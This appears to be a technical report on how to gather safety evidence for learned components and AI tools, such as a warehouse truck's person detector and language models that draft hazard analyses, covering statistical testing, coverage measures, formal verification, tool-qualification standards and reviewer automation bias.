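Simulation can reduce the number of tests needed by making rare situations common, a method statisticians call importance sampling. Suppose 1 encounter in 10,000 combines glare with a grey jacket, and the detector misses a tenth of the people in these encounters and nobody else. Its overall miss rate is 1 in 100,000, so the maker would need about 100,000 ordinary encounters to see one miss. If the simulator draws half of its encounters from the difficult group, 1,000 runs will contain about 500 difficult encounters and 50 misses. The maker then multiplies each miss by 0.0001/0.5, the true share of difficult encounters divided by the simulated share. The estimated miss rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000.

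The method assumes that the simulator reproduces the detector's real misses and that the maker knows how common the difficult situations are. If glare and grey jackets coincide in 1 encounter in 1,000, the true miss rate is ten times the estimate, and further simulation will not reveal this error. The method also treats any situation the simulator cannot generate as having no risk. Weighted simulation therefore strengthens the measured-performance view only when someone has argued for these assumptions, ideally in a safety case.

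Testing the parts of the truck separately works for the brakes, because physics predicts how they behave between the tested loads and speeds, but it can lengthen the test for the network. If the camera, network and brakes can each cause a dangerous failure, they have to share the permitted failure rate. With a third each, the network would need 9 million failure-free hours instead of 3 million.

The saving is larger when several parts back each other up and must fail together to cause harm, but the maker has to show how often that happens. Butler and Finelli give an example with separately written programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for a century, see no joint failure and conclude that the failures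 are independent. Their estimate of the joint failure rate would be hundreds of times too low.

A simple protective layer avoids part of this difficulty because engineers can analyse it as well as test it. Suppose the maker has to show that the truck fails to stop in fewer than 1 in a million encounters. With the network alone, that takes 3 million encounters without a miss. Now suppose the probability that the scanner channel contains a dangerous fault is at most 1 in 1,000. Under Littlewood and Rushby's bound, which leaves out shared parts such as the brakes, the network can then miss 1 person in 1,000, and the test needs only 3,000 encounters without a miss. Of the four methods, this one has the assumption that is easiest to check in a warehouse, and it gives a clear reason to use conventional protection for hazards that the scanner can detect.

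### Which conditions and which version

Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another. Suppose a thousand trucks run for 3 million hours without a failure, and 1 percent of those hours are in warehouses with polished floors, which reflect the lamps. The fleet has only 30,000 hours of evidence for these warehouses, so the 3/*p* rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, a hundred times the SIL 2 limit. An operator with polished floors could not rely on the fleet's overall result.

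The result also applies to only one version. If the truck fails in month three and the developers retrain the network, the new network may have a fault that the old one did not. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that only another long run without failure can restore confidence. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper cites earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to restart the count. With the uniform prior, a program that failed on demand 100 would need 4,702 demands in total if the count restarted, but 9,229 if the failure still counted.

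Waymo's miles raise the same difficulty, since they come from a series of software versions in several cities. The total shows how the company's service has performed over the years, but not the failure rate of the version now on the road, which has driven only part of that distance.

### What data would settle the dispute

The four views differ partly because nobody has checked how well each kind of early evidence predicts later failures. To check this, makers would have to record a target failure rate and their confidence of meeting it before release, then publish the failures and hours of use for each version. If assessors were 90 percent confident that each of 50 detectors would meet its target, about 45 should do so. A much lower number among products developed under a standard such as ISO/PAS 8800 would count against the process view, and a similar result among products with well-argued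 safety cases would count against the view that relies on those cases. At a target of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a fleet of a thousand trucks could test one detector against its target in about four months of continuous running, as long as nobody changed the network during that time.

Makers could collect much of this without relying on the network for safety by fitting the camera to trucks that a scanner already protects and recording what the network would have done. Each time the scanner detected a person whom the camera missed, the maker would learn of a miss without anyone being hurt. Makers could also use the log to work out how often both devices fail together, if they had an independent record, such as ceiling-camera footage, of the people neither device detected.

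False alarms are harder to judge because once the truck has braked, nobody can observe whether it would have hit someone. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note that analysts must then reconstruct the missing outcome, usually with a model that may be wrong. The scanner also provides no check on the worker leaning out above its plane, so people would have to review the ceiling footage and count the misses there.

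## Whether coverage measures and mathematical proofs can fill the gaps in testing

Even a long test run gives no information about situations that did not arise during it. Coverage measures are meant to show testers what they have left out. A mathematical proof goes further because it covers every input in a stated range, including untested ones.

### From lines of code to neurons

Code coverage, the share of a program's lines and branches that tests have executed, is almost useless for a typical image network, since nearly any picture runs all the code. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of code in each of 15 networks.

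The paper proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is one of the network's calculating units, and a test covers it if the neuron's output exceeds a chosen threshold. The same ten inputs covered at most 34 percent of a network's neurons, and at most 1.5 percent in the three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It therefore seemed possible to use neuron coverage to tell a thorough test set from a poor one.

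How easily tests reach high neuron coverage depends on the network and on the activation threshold above which a neuron counts as covered. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly every neuron, and adds that testers can still find faulty behaviour after reaching 100 percent. Researchers responded with stricter criteria, such as one that divides each neuron's output range into sections and requires tests to reach every section.

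A stricter coverage criterion doesn't fix a more basic weakness. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high neuron coverage may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. If neither set shows anyone sitting on a pallet, the truck's network may have no neurons that respond specifically to this posture, so the tests could activate every neuron without including an example of it.

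### Whether higher neuron coverage finds more faults

In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified programs that alter images until a network gets them wrong, so that the programs favoured images that activate more neurons. The resulting tests had higher coverage but found fewer defects. The images also looked less natural, and the network's predictions for them were more heavily skewed towards particular outputs.

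Earlier studies reported that high-coverage tests were good at finding faults, but *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that this was more likely due to the search for misleading images that produced the tests. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of many test subsets with the number of faults each found, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. The replication study *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) is slightly more favourable to coverage. It found that coverage-driven tests were less effective overall than direct attacks on the network, but exposed some defects that retraining on the attack images did not repair.

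*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposed a more refined measure, neural coverage, which measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons vary, separately and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that this score can fall when testers add tests. If two images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the first two are still in the test set. The original proposal avoids this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.4 percent below the highest.

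They also created 101 deliberately faulty versions of a network. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them. Slightly altered copies that left the original network's answers unchanged exposed 46, although the proposal had assumed that such copies make a weaker test set. This result shows that the assumed ranking is unreliable, but a difference of two is too small to show that altered images are better. Kim and colleagues add that most studies of coverage have counted only adversarial examples (images altered on purpose to mislead a network) as faults, and that nobody has assembled a comprehensive benchmark of real faults.

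On this evidence, the fact that tests activated 95 percent of the neurons is not a good reason for an assessor to accept the truck. Makers may also struggle to obtain the figure. In *ADEPT*, Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) cite interviews in which industrial developers said such measures were hard to use, and offer a program that runs several of them in the same way.

### Counting combinations of conditions

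Testers can instead measure how well their images cover the conditions in the warehouse. The truck's test plan varies five conditions: posture, lighting, clothing, distance and how much of the worker a pallet hides. Suppose the developers filmed every combination, except that they filmed crouching workers only under full lighting.

| What testers count | Covered | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
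| Pairs of values | 112 | 115 | 97% |
| Groups of three values | 360 | 387 | 93% |
| Complete combinations | 351 | 432 | 81% |

All three percentages describe the same gap, so a figure of 97 percent alone could easily mislead an assessor. The missing pairs are crouching in a dim aisle, in glare and under a flickering lamp. A list of these pairs is more useful because the developers can film each one, whereas they cannot tell from a list of inactive neurons what to film.

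The weakness is that people have to write the list of conditions, and the score does not reflect any condition they leave out. If all the images show a dry floor and an engineer adds "floor dry or wet" to the list, the number of pairs rises to 149, of which the images cover 129. Coverage drops from 97 to 87 percent, although neither the images nor the network has changed.

Input distribution coverage is meant to find the conditions automatically. A second network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and testers count which combinations of those numbers their images contain. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection, which makes it more promising than neuron coverage. But the numbers are unlabelled, so testers may find it hard to work out what to film when a combination is missing. The second network may also fail to represent conditions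 missing from its training images.

### How a verifier proves something about a network

Formal verification starts with a property, which is a statement about every input in a defined region. For the truck, a property might be that the network still outputs "person" for a particular photograph of a worker when each pixel's brightness changes by up to 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Testers could never try all of these images. A verifier instead calculates the lowest and highest values that each neuron can take across the region, layer by layer, until it has bounds on the output.

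A network with two neurons is small enough to check by hand. Its only input, *x*, is the change in a photograph's brightness, from −1 (much darker) to 1 (much brighter). The neurons calculate

*a* = max(0, *x* + 1) and *b* = max(0, *x*)

and the output is *s* = *a* − *b* + 0.5. The truck brakes if *s* is above 0, and the property is that it brakes for every *x* from −1 to 1.

1. Across the whole range, *a* lies between 0 and 2 and *b* between 0 and 1.
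2. From these bounds alone, *s* could be as low as 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the property is undecided. The bound is too pessimistic, because *a* is 0 only when *x* is −1, and *b* is 1 only when *x* is 1.
3. The verifier splits the range at 0, where *b* switches on. For *x* from −1 to 0, *b* is 0 and *a* is at least 0, so *s* is at least 0.5.
4. For *x* from 0 to 1, *a* is at least 1 and *b* is at most 1, so *s* is again at least 0.5. The property is proved.

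If the output were *a* − *b* − 0.5 instead, setting *x* to −1 would give −0.5 and the truck would not brake. This one counterexample disproves the property, and the developers can examine it. If the verifier runs out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample, the property stays undecided.

Splitting takes a lot of computation because each neuron that can switch on or off may double the number of cases. A network with 300 such neurons could have about 10⁹⁰ cases. Current verifiers avoid most of this work by using straight-line bounds, which reflect how different neurons depend on the same input and often settle many cases at once.

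### From ACAS Xu to today's networks

Researchers first applied this approach to a realistic safety problem with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. It uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and chooses among five turning advisories. A property can require, for instance, that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

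The original researchers wrote ten properties, which produce 186 problems across the networks. Some took seconds and others days, and a few runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers have now solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The verifiers proved that the network satisfies the property in 139 problems and violates it for at least one input in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

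The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94 percent. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table shows the winner's results on the networks most relevant to the truck, with ACAS Xu for comparison.

| Network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters | Advice obeys a rule across a range of flight states | 139 | 47 | 0 | 116 seconds |
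| Small object detector, 52 × 52 pixels | Object still detected after slight pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 | 300 seconds on average |
| Indoor object recognition, up to 7.4 million parameters | Same answer after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 | About 210 seconds on average |
| Traffic-sign recognition, up to 1.8 million parameters | Same answer after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 | 480 seconds |
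| Small vision transformers, up to 76,000 parameters | Same answer after changes of 1 brightness step | 123 | 0 | 77 | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet-16, 138 million parameters | Same answer after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 | 20 minutes on average |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The winner solved every problem for the largest network but left over a third undecided for the much smaller transformers. The share of problems solved also depends on which ones people submit. Some proposers removed easy problems, while others chose regions small enough to make the problems solvable.

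Those regions can be very small. The indoor recognition problems allow camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. At 1.5 metres per second and 20 pictures a second, the truck moves 75 millimetres between pictures, about 7,500 times as far.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify over larger regions, but the network may become less accurate. In one set of image classifiers in the competition, a network trained to withstand changes of 2 brightness steps classified 84 percent of ordinary images correctly, compared with 57 percent for the same design trained for 8 steps.

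Verifiers can also give incorrect results. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result for the winner, and 94 and 58 for two other verifiers, counting missing counterexamples as incorrect. A false proof can also go unnoticed, because the judges reject one only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a verifier that finished tenth overall reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. The difference could be due to a better method or an error, and the competition results can't show which. The organisers want future verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

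Building a verifier has become easier. A two-person team built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it finished second, with 3,108 problems solved and no recorded errors.

### How ISO/IEC 24029 sorts the evidence

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers robustness, which is a network's ability to keep performing properly when its inputs vary. Part 1, ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that describes three kinds of evidence. For the truck, they might look like this:

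- **Statistical:** Testers brighten 2,000 photographs of workers and measure the share in which the network still detects the person.
- **Formal:** A verifier proves that no brightness change within a stated range can make the network miss the worker in a given photograph.
- **Empirical:** Engineers drive the truck through the warehouse under flickering lamps and judge how it behaves.

According to Nemko, developers who follow the report first state measurable robustness goals and then plan tests that combine the three types of method. Part 2, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), is a full standard on how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which it treats as a complement to statistical testing. It allows for proofs, counterexamples and inconclusive results. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft and has reached the close of voting, according to ISO's *Artificial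 intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*.

Parts 2 and 3 cover how to choose and use methods, but they do not specify how robust the system must be. A maker could follow Part 2 and prove that the detector tolerates a brightness change of one step, even if the warehouse lighting varies by thirty. The maker has to determine the required range from the hazard analysis and from measurements in the warehouse.

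### What nobody can write down

A proof covers only the stated property, and "recognise every person" has no complete mathematical statement. To state it completely, engineers would need a formula that separates all images containing a person from all other images, and that formula would itself be a perfect detector.

Engineers therefore state properties about small changes to particular photographs. If the worker takes one step to the left, thousands of pixels change by large amounts, and the property no longer covers the new picture. As with the stability check on test images, a property that only requires the answer to stay the same can hold when the answer is wrong.

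One way to describe more meaningful regions is to attach an image-generating network. In one set of competition problems, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network and checks a whole range of distances and surroundings. The winner proved 8 of these 21 problems and refuted 12. But the proofs hold only for pictures that the generator can draw, so they don't cover a posture it never learned.

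### How much weight partial proofs deserve

Supporters of formal verification reply that proving even a partial property can remove a whole class of failures. Their argument is strongest when the inputs are physical quantities. Suppose the truck had a small learned speed controller whose inputs were free distance, speed and load. Engineers could fully specify the requirement that it command full braking whenever the free distance is below 2.5 metres, at every permitted speed and load. The competition included 12 comparable problems, which asked whether a control system met safety conditions across its entire range of states. The winner solved all 12, proving that the conditions held in 6 and did not hold in the other 6. A proof for the truck's controller would guarantee that it commands full braking when it receives a correct distance below 2.5 metres, although the camera could still cause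 a failure by supplying a wrong distance.

Industry is also interested in such properties. Collins Aerospace, which has to satisfy aviation's process rules, submitted networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. Some of the properties require the prediction to move in the right direction when the inputs change. Several verifiers solved all 62 problems and found that the property did not hold in 17 of them.

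Proofs about many photographs can serve as statistical evidence about the detector itself, whereas a proof about one photograph shows little. If a verifier proves that the detector tolerates camera noise on each of 600 independently chosen photographs of workers, the 3/*p* rule gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 200 similar photographs lack that tolerance. This result is useful for assessing noise, but it gives no information about workers whom the detector misses in a clear picture.

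How much such results should count depends on what causes misses in practice. Makers could find this out from the logs of trucks that a scanner protects. Suppose they investigate 200 misses by detectors that nobody has formally verified. If 80 of these break a property that a verifier could have checked before release, proofs could have helped developers prevent up to 40 percent of the misses. If only 2 do, the money would be better spent on filming more people. The same 200 misses would also supply some of the real faults that Kim and colleagues say are lacking, and researchers could check whether, among test sets of equal size, those with higher coverage reveal more of these faults.

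## How learned tools are chosen and accepted for planning, design and evaluation work

Engineers also use learned models to plan, design and evaluate products. These models do not run on the truck, but their errors can still make it unsafe. Suppose a language model drafts the truck's hazard analysis and leaves out the worker leaning out from a shelf. The engineers then write no safety requirement for that worker, collect no images of the posture and stage no trials with it. Because every later test is based on the hazard analysis, the truck can pass them all without being tested for this hazard.

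To accept a learned tool, the maker has to know whether anyone will catch its errors before they enter a plan, design or safety judgement. That depends as much on the work surrounding the tool as on the tool itself.

### Usage levels B1 and B2 in practice

TR 5469 places AI that engineers use only during development at usage level B1 if the function they develop with it can make automated decisions, and at B2 if it cannot. The truck's stop function brakes automatically, so a language model that helps develop it is at B1. The same model would be at B2 if engineers used it to develop a lens check that only reports dirt and cannot brake the truck.

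The levels are therefore a poor guide to how much harm a tool's error could do. A program that tidies the wording of requirements and one that writes the braking code are both at B1 if they contain AI. A language model that drafts hazard analyses is also hard to place in class II, because nobody has a method for showing that its list of hazards is complete. If it belongs in class III, the classification table, read literally, would bar the maker from using it even if engineers repeated the whole analysis themselves.

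The document also has no method for AI used in inherently safe design, such as a learned optimiser that proposes a warehouse layout in which trucks and people never share an aisle. If the optimiser did not account for the cleaners' route, the maker may already have decided, based on the layout, that an aisle used by both trucks and cleaners needs no further protection.

### How existing standards grade tools

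The older rules on tools handle checking better. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 sorts offline tools into three classes. The draft third edition of part 3 that IEC circulated covers any software used to develop a safety-related system and has specific requirements for support tools such as compilers and test programs.

| Class | What an error in the tool can do | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
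| T1 | Nothing to the executable code or its data | A text editor for the requirements |
| T2 | Leave a fault undiscovered, but not create one | A simulator that tests the detector |
| T3 | Put a fault into the executable code or its data | A compiler, or the program that trains the network |

For T2 and T3 tools, developers need documentation of what the tool does and an assessment of how far they rely on it. For T3 tools, they also need evidence that the tool behaves as documented, from validation tests, a record of successful use, or both. Without that evidence, they need effective measures against faults the tool might introduce.

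A language model that drafts the hazard analysis falls into T1, because the standard's examples of T1 include requirements tools that generate no code. The maker would therefore need no evidence that the model works. This exemption made sense when requirements tools only stored what engineers typed. But a model that determines which hazards appear in the document can do as much damage as a faulty compiler, so the maker should treat it as at least T2 despite the examples.

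The automotive standard ISO 26262 grades tools in two steps. Engineers first ask whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If so, they estimate how likely they are to prevent or catch the error. A high chance gives tool confidence level 1, a medium chance level 2 and a low chance level 3. Tools at level 1 need no qualification, and neither do tools whose errors cannot affect safety. At levels 2 and 3, developers qualify the tool through methods such as validation tests, a review of how its supplier built it, or evidence from earlier use.

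Aviation's tool standard, DO-330, applies when developers use a tool to remove, reduce or automate required work and nobody verifies the output. It has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on how critical the aircraft software is and how developers use the tool.

| Aircraft software level | Tool's output becomes part of the software | Tool checks the software, and developers skip other work because of it | Tool only checks the software |
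|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The middle column covers an easily overlooked risk of learned tools. If a program searches the truck's code for errors and the engineers then cancel their manual review, that review can no longer catch errors the program misses.

Qualifying a language model by these rules would be difficult. Testers can judge a compiler's output against the language definition, but they have no such definition for a complete hazard analysis, and the same request may produce a different draft the next time. For most uses, the maker's realistic option is to check the output. If the check is good enough, neither ISO 26262 nor DO-330 requires the tool to be qualified.

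### A drafted hazard analysis with and without a full check

Suppose a perfect analysis of the truck would list 200 hazardous events, and the model's draft leaves out 20 of them. The number still missing at the end depends on what the engineers do with the draft.

| What the engineers do | Events still missing |
|---|---|
| Accept the draft | 20 |
| Read the draft, and notice 8 of the omissions | 12 |
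| Write their own analysis without seeing the draft, also omit 20, and merge the lists | 2 if the omissions are independent |
| The same, but 5 events are ones that both overlook | About 6 |

The third row is 20 × 20 / 200. The fourth row adds the 5 shared omissions to about one chance overlap among the other 15 on each side. Shared omissions are likely because the model learned from documents that engineers wrote.

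Under ISO 26262, accepting the draft gives a low chance of catching an error, which puts the tool at tool confidence level 3. A full independent analysis could bring it down to level 1 if the chance of catching an error counts as "high", but the standard attaches no percentage to that term. In the last row, the analysis catches only about 14 of the model's 20 omissions. The assessor has to decide whether that is enough when an omission could kill someone.

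The engineers' independent analysis takes as long as it would without the model, so the maker saves no labour. The result is more complete, though, because the merged list is missing about 6 events, compared with 20 for the engineers' list alone. The case for the tool is therefore strong as a supplement to the engineers' analysis but much weaker as a replacement.

### How language models perform on real hazard analyses

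The best measurements for this task come from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial hazard analyses, all about a car that produces drive force its driver did not ask for. A fixed table in ISO 26262 turns ratings for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or "QM", the grade without special safety requirements.

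Wu and colleagues tested nine language models on 1,000 cases. For each case, the models were given three solved examples and a description of the situation, including the road, weather, speeds and distances. They described the hazardous event and the people at risk, then rated the event. Each model was tested twice, once answering directly and once writing out its reasoning first, and the results were compared with the experts' ratings. The integrity levels were scored by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, falls with both missed and wrongly assigned grades, and counts rare and common grades equally.

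The best score was 0.261. A short list of hand-written rules scored 0.171, which was higher than the scores of 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. For controllability, the rules beat 13 of the 18, although they depended only on whether anyone was in the driver's seat and whether the other road user was closer than the safe distance. A maker who compared the language models only with one another would have missed this.

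The models also erred in the dangerous direction. They gave a "QM" to 14.9 percent of the cases that experts had rated A, B or C, and to 41.0 percent when they wrote out their reasoning first. Among cases that experts had rated C, the highest grade in the data, the share rose from 10.8 to 39.2 percent. Written reasoning thus came with many more lost safety requirements, although it can look like a safeguard because an engineer can read it. The usual accuracy score could hide this. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning raised accuracy from 38.7 to 44.6 percent while the macro-F1 fell from 0.259 to 0.202.

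Wu and colleagues trace many wrong grades to controllability. In one case, a pedestrian crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing from 40 kilometres per hour. Even at constant speed, the car would take about three seconds to reach the pedestrian. The experts rated the situation easy to control, which gave ASIL B. The model rated it nearly uncontrollable, which gave ASIL D in the same table. This error would waste money but would not remove protection, as a mistaken "QM" would.

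They conclude that current models suit hazard exploration and documentation better than unsupervised risk assessment. The evidence against unsupervised risk assessment is stronger than the evidence for the other two uses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored close to 1 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for the chain of events leading to harm was 0.200. The benchmark may account for part of that low score. In a printed example, the experts' answer mentions a downhill road and the model's answer mentions a straight one, but the printed scenario doesn't mention a slope.

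The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model would think of situations like the worker leaning out from a shelf, because each case already describes its situation. For the truck, identifying these situations is the most important step. Two experts reviewing the same benchmark case agreed only about 90 percent of the time before a third settled their differences, and OpenAI and Google have released newer models since the study.

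### The FDA's seven steps

A tool that is unsafe for one decision may be acceptable for another, so its maker has to start by defining the decision it will inform. The most developed public scheme for this is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It has seven steps and adapts ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices.

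1. Define the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's exact role and what other evidence will count.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

Model risk combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is the severity and probability of a bad outcome if the decision is wrong. The company rates the consequence without regard to how it uses the model, so adding a check can lower only the influence.

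The FDA gives two hypothetical examples of model risk. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose and which stay in hospital for 24 hours. The model's influence on the decision and the consequence of an error are both high, so the model risk is high. In the second, a camera system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The consequence of an error is high because a wrong volume could lead to a wrong dose. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, so the model's influence is low and its risk is medium.

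The second rating is sound for some faults and too generous for others. Suppose a batch has 10,000 vials and the manufacturer measures 50. If the filling machine drifts and underfills 10 percent of the vials, the sample will almost certainly include one of them. If the camera system misses 20 isolated underfilled vials, the sample has only about a 10 percent chance of including any. The sample is independent of the model, but it hardly reduces the model's influence on whether isolated faults are caught. The truck's maker would face the same problem if engineers checked a random tenth of the hazard analysis, because a sample of the listed events contains none of the missing ones.

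If the evidence turns out to be too weak in step 7, under the FDA's draft the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, put controls around the risk, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the use. The FDA also suggests discussing the risk rating and the plan with the agency before testing. This would mean a company does not have to defend a threshold it chose after seeing the results.

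The scheme is still a draft, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In January 2026 the agency and the European Medicines Agency added ten general principles for AI in drug development. The latest list of planned documents from the FDA's drug centre includes one on software assurance for AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. The departure of the commissioner and the chief AI officer has made the pace of this work uncertain, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

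The agency's own reviewers also use learned tools. Bilodeau describes Elsa, a language model that writes and summarises reports to speed up reviews. Bilodeau also describes plans from December 2025 to use AI agents in reviews of products before they go on sale. The seven steps are meant for companies, not the agency. If a summary left out poor results in one group of patients, the reviewer would have the same difficulty as an engineer reading an incomplete hazard analysis.

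### A selection procedure

The tool rules and the FDA's steps combine into a procedure that works for any of these tasks. The table shows this procedure applied to the truck's hazard analysis.

| What the maker defines | For the hazard-analysis tool |
|---|---|
| Decision the tool informs | Which hazardous events get a safety requirement |
| Cost of an error | An omitted event can leave a worker unprotected, and a surplus one costs an engineer an hour |
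| Valid input range | Driverless trucks on indoor floors, described in the maker's standard form |
| Comparison method | Drafts for older trucks, checked against unpublished analyses and incident records, and against a plain checklist |
| Acceptance threshold | No omissions among 300 known events if the tool replaces an analyst |
| Reviewer's task | List the events before seeing the draft, then explain every difference |
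| Fallback | The engineers' own analysis stands if the input is outside the range or the tool fails its test |

The first two entries correspond to the FDA's steps 1 to 3, and the comparison and threshold correspond to step 4. The draft has no separate step for the reviewer's task, although it recommends evaluating the person and the model as a team when a person is involved. Naming the task separately helps because "an engineer reviews the output" can mean anything from a glance to a second analysis.

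The comparison cases need to be unpublished, since a language model may have seen published ones in training and would then be repeating the answers. The comparison also includes a plain checklist because the rules in SAFARI did so well. If a free checklist finds as many events as the model, the maker has no reason to take on the model's risks.

The threshold depends on the tool's role. If the model omits none of 300 known events, the 3/*p* rule lets the maker be 95 percent confident that it omits fewer than 1 in 100. Events from the same truck are not fully independent, however, so the maker would need more than 300. A model that omits 1 in 10 would almost certainly fail this test, but it could be worth having as a second opinion beside a full analysis if it regularly contributed events that the engineers had missed.

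### Radiotherapy plans and simulated brakes

Radiotherapy shows how much the comparison method can change the result. A treatment plan specifies the directions and strengths of the radiation beams, to give the tumour the intended dose and the surrounding organs as little as possible. Although the planning program does not treat the patient directly, an error in the plan carries over into the treatment. In 2021, McIntosh and colleagues at a Toronto cancer centre reported in *Nature Medicine* on a learned planner for prostate cancer. Doctors compared its plans with human planners' plans without knowing which was which, first for 50 past patients and then for 50 current ones, who were treated with the plan the doctors selected.

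The doctors found 89 percent of the learned plans acceptable and preferred them in 72 percent of comparisons. The median planning time fell from 118 to 47 hours. But the doctors preferred the learned plan in 83 percent of comparisons for past patients and only 61 percent for patients about to be treated. The share of learned plans they found acceptable fell less, from 92 to 86 percent. A hospital that had tested only on past patients would have overestimated how often its doctors would use the tool.

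The trial also had an unusually good fallback, because every patient had a human plan ready. A hospital that adopts the planner to save time will stop making a human plan for every patient. For the roughly one in nine patients whose learned plan is unacceptable, a doctor will then have to recognise the fault without another plan to compare it with.

In design work, engineers train networks to imitate slow simulations. A network that predicts a truck's stopping distance in a fraction of a second lets designers try thousands of brake arrangements instead of dozens. Engineers should check what such a network was compared with before accepting claims about its performance. In a 2024 review in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, McGreivy and Hakim examined papers claiming that a network outperformed a standard numerical method on fluid-flow equations, and found that 60 of 76 had used a weak version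 of that method in the comparison.

Even an accurate substitute for the full simulation can mislead designers who use it to choose the best design. Suppose 10,000 brake designs all stop the truck in exactly 2 metres, and the network's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The design with the shortest predicted distance will appear to stop the truck in about 1.81 metres, because it is the one whose distance the network underestimated most. A test showing that the network is right on average would not reveal this. The maker therefore has to run the full simulation on the chosen design, and then a brake trial with a loaded truck.

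A network trained on loads of up to 1,000 kilograms will still produce a plausible stopping distance for 1,400 kilograms, even though that load is outside its valid input range. Two lines of ordinary code can compare each request with the training range and send anything outside it to the slow simulation.

AI-written code is in some ways the easiest case. The tool is in class T3, but its output is ordinary software that engineers can read, trace to requirements and test like any other, so nobody has to accept the network that wrote it. However, the checks must not come from the same source. For example, the truck may restart only after the scanner's zone has stayed empty for two seconds. Suppose a coding assistant misreads this and writes a program that adds up all the empty time since the stop. If the assistant also writes the test, the test may cover only a person who steps out of the zone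 and stays out, and the program passes. An engineer working from the requirement might write a test in which the person steps back in after 1.5 seconds and then leaves again. The program fails this test because it restarts the truck half a second after the person leaves the second time.

### Reviewers who accept the machine's errors

Makers often assume that a tool is safe as long as a qualified person reviews its output. Dratsch and colleagues tested that assumption in a 2023 study in *Radiology*. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

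| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The answers didn't affect any patient's treatment, so the radiologists may have been less careful than usual. On the other hand, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which gave the radiologists far more practice at disagreeing with the tool than a reviewer would get with one that errs once in a hundred cases.

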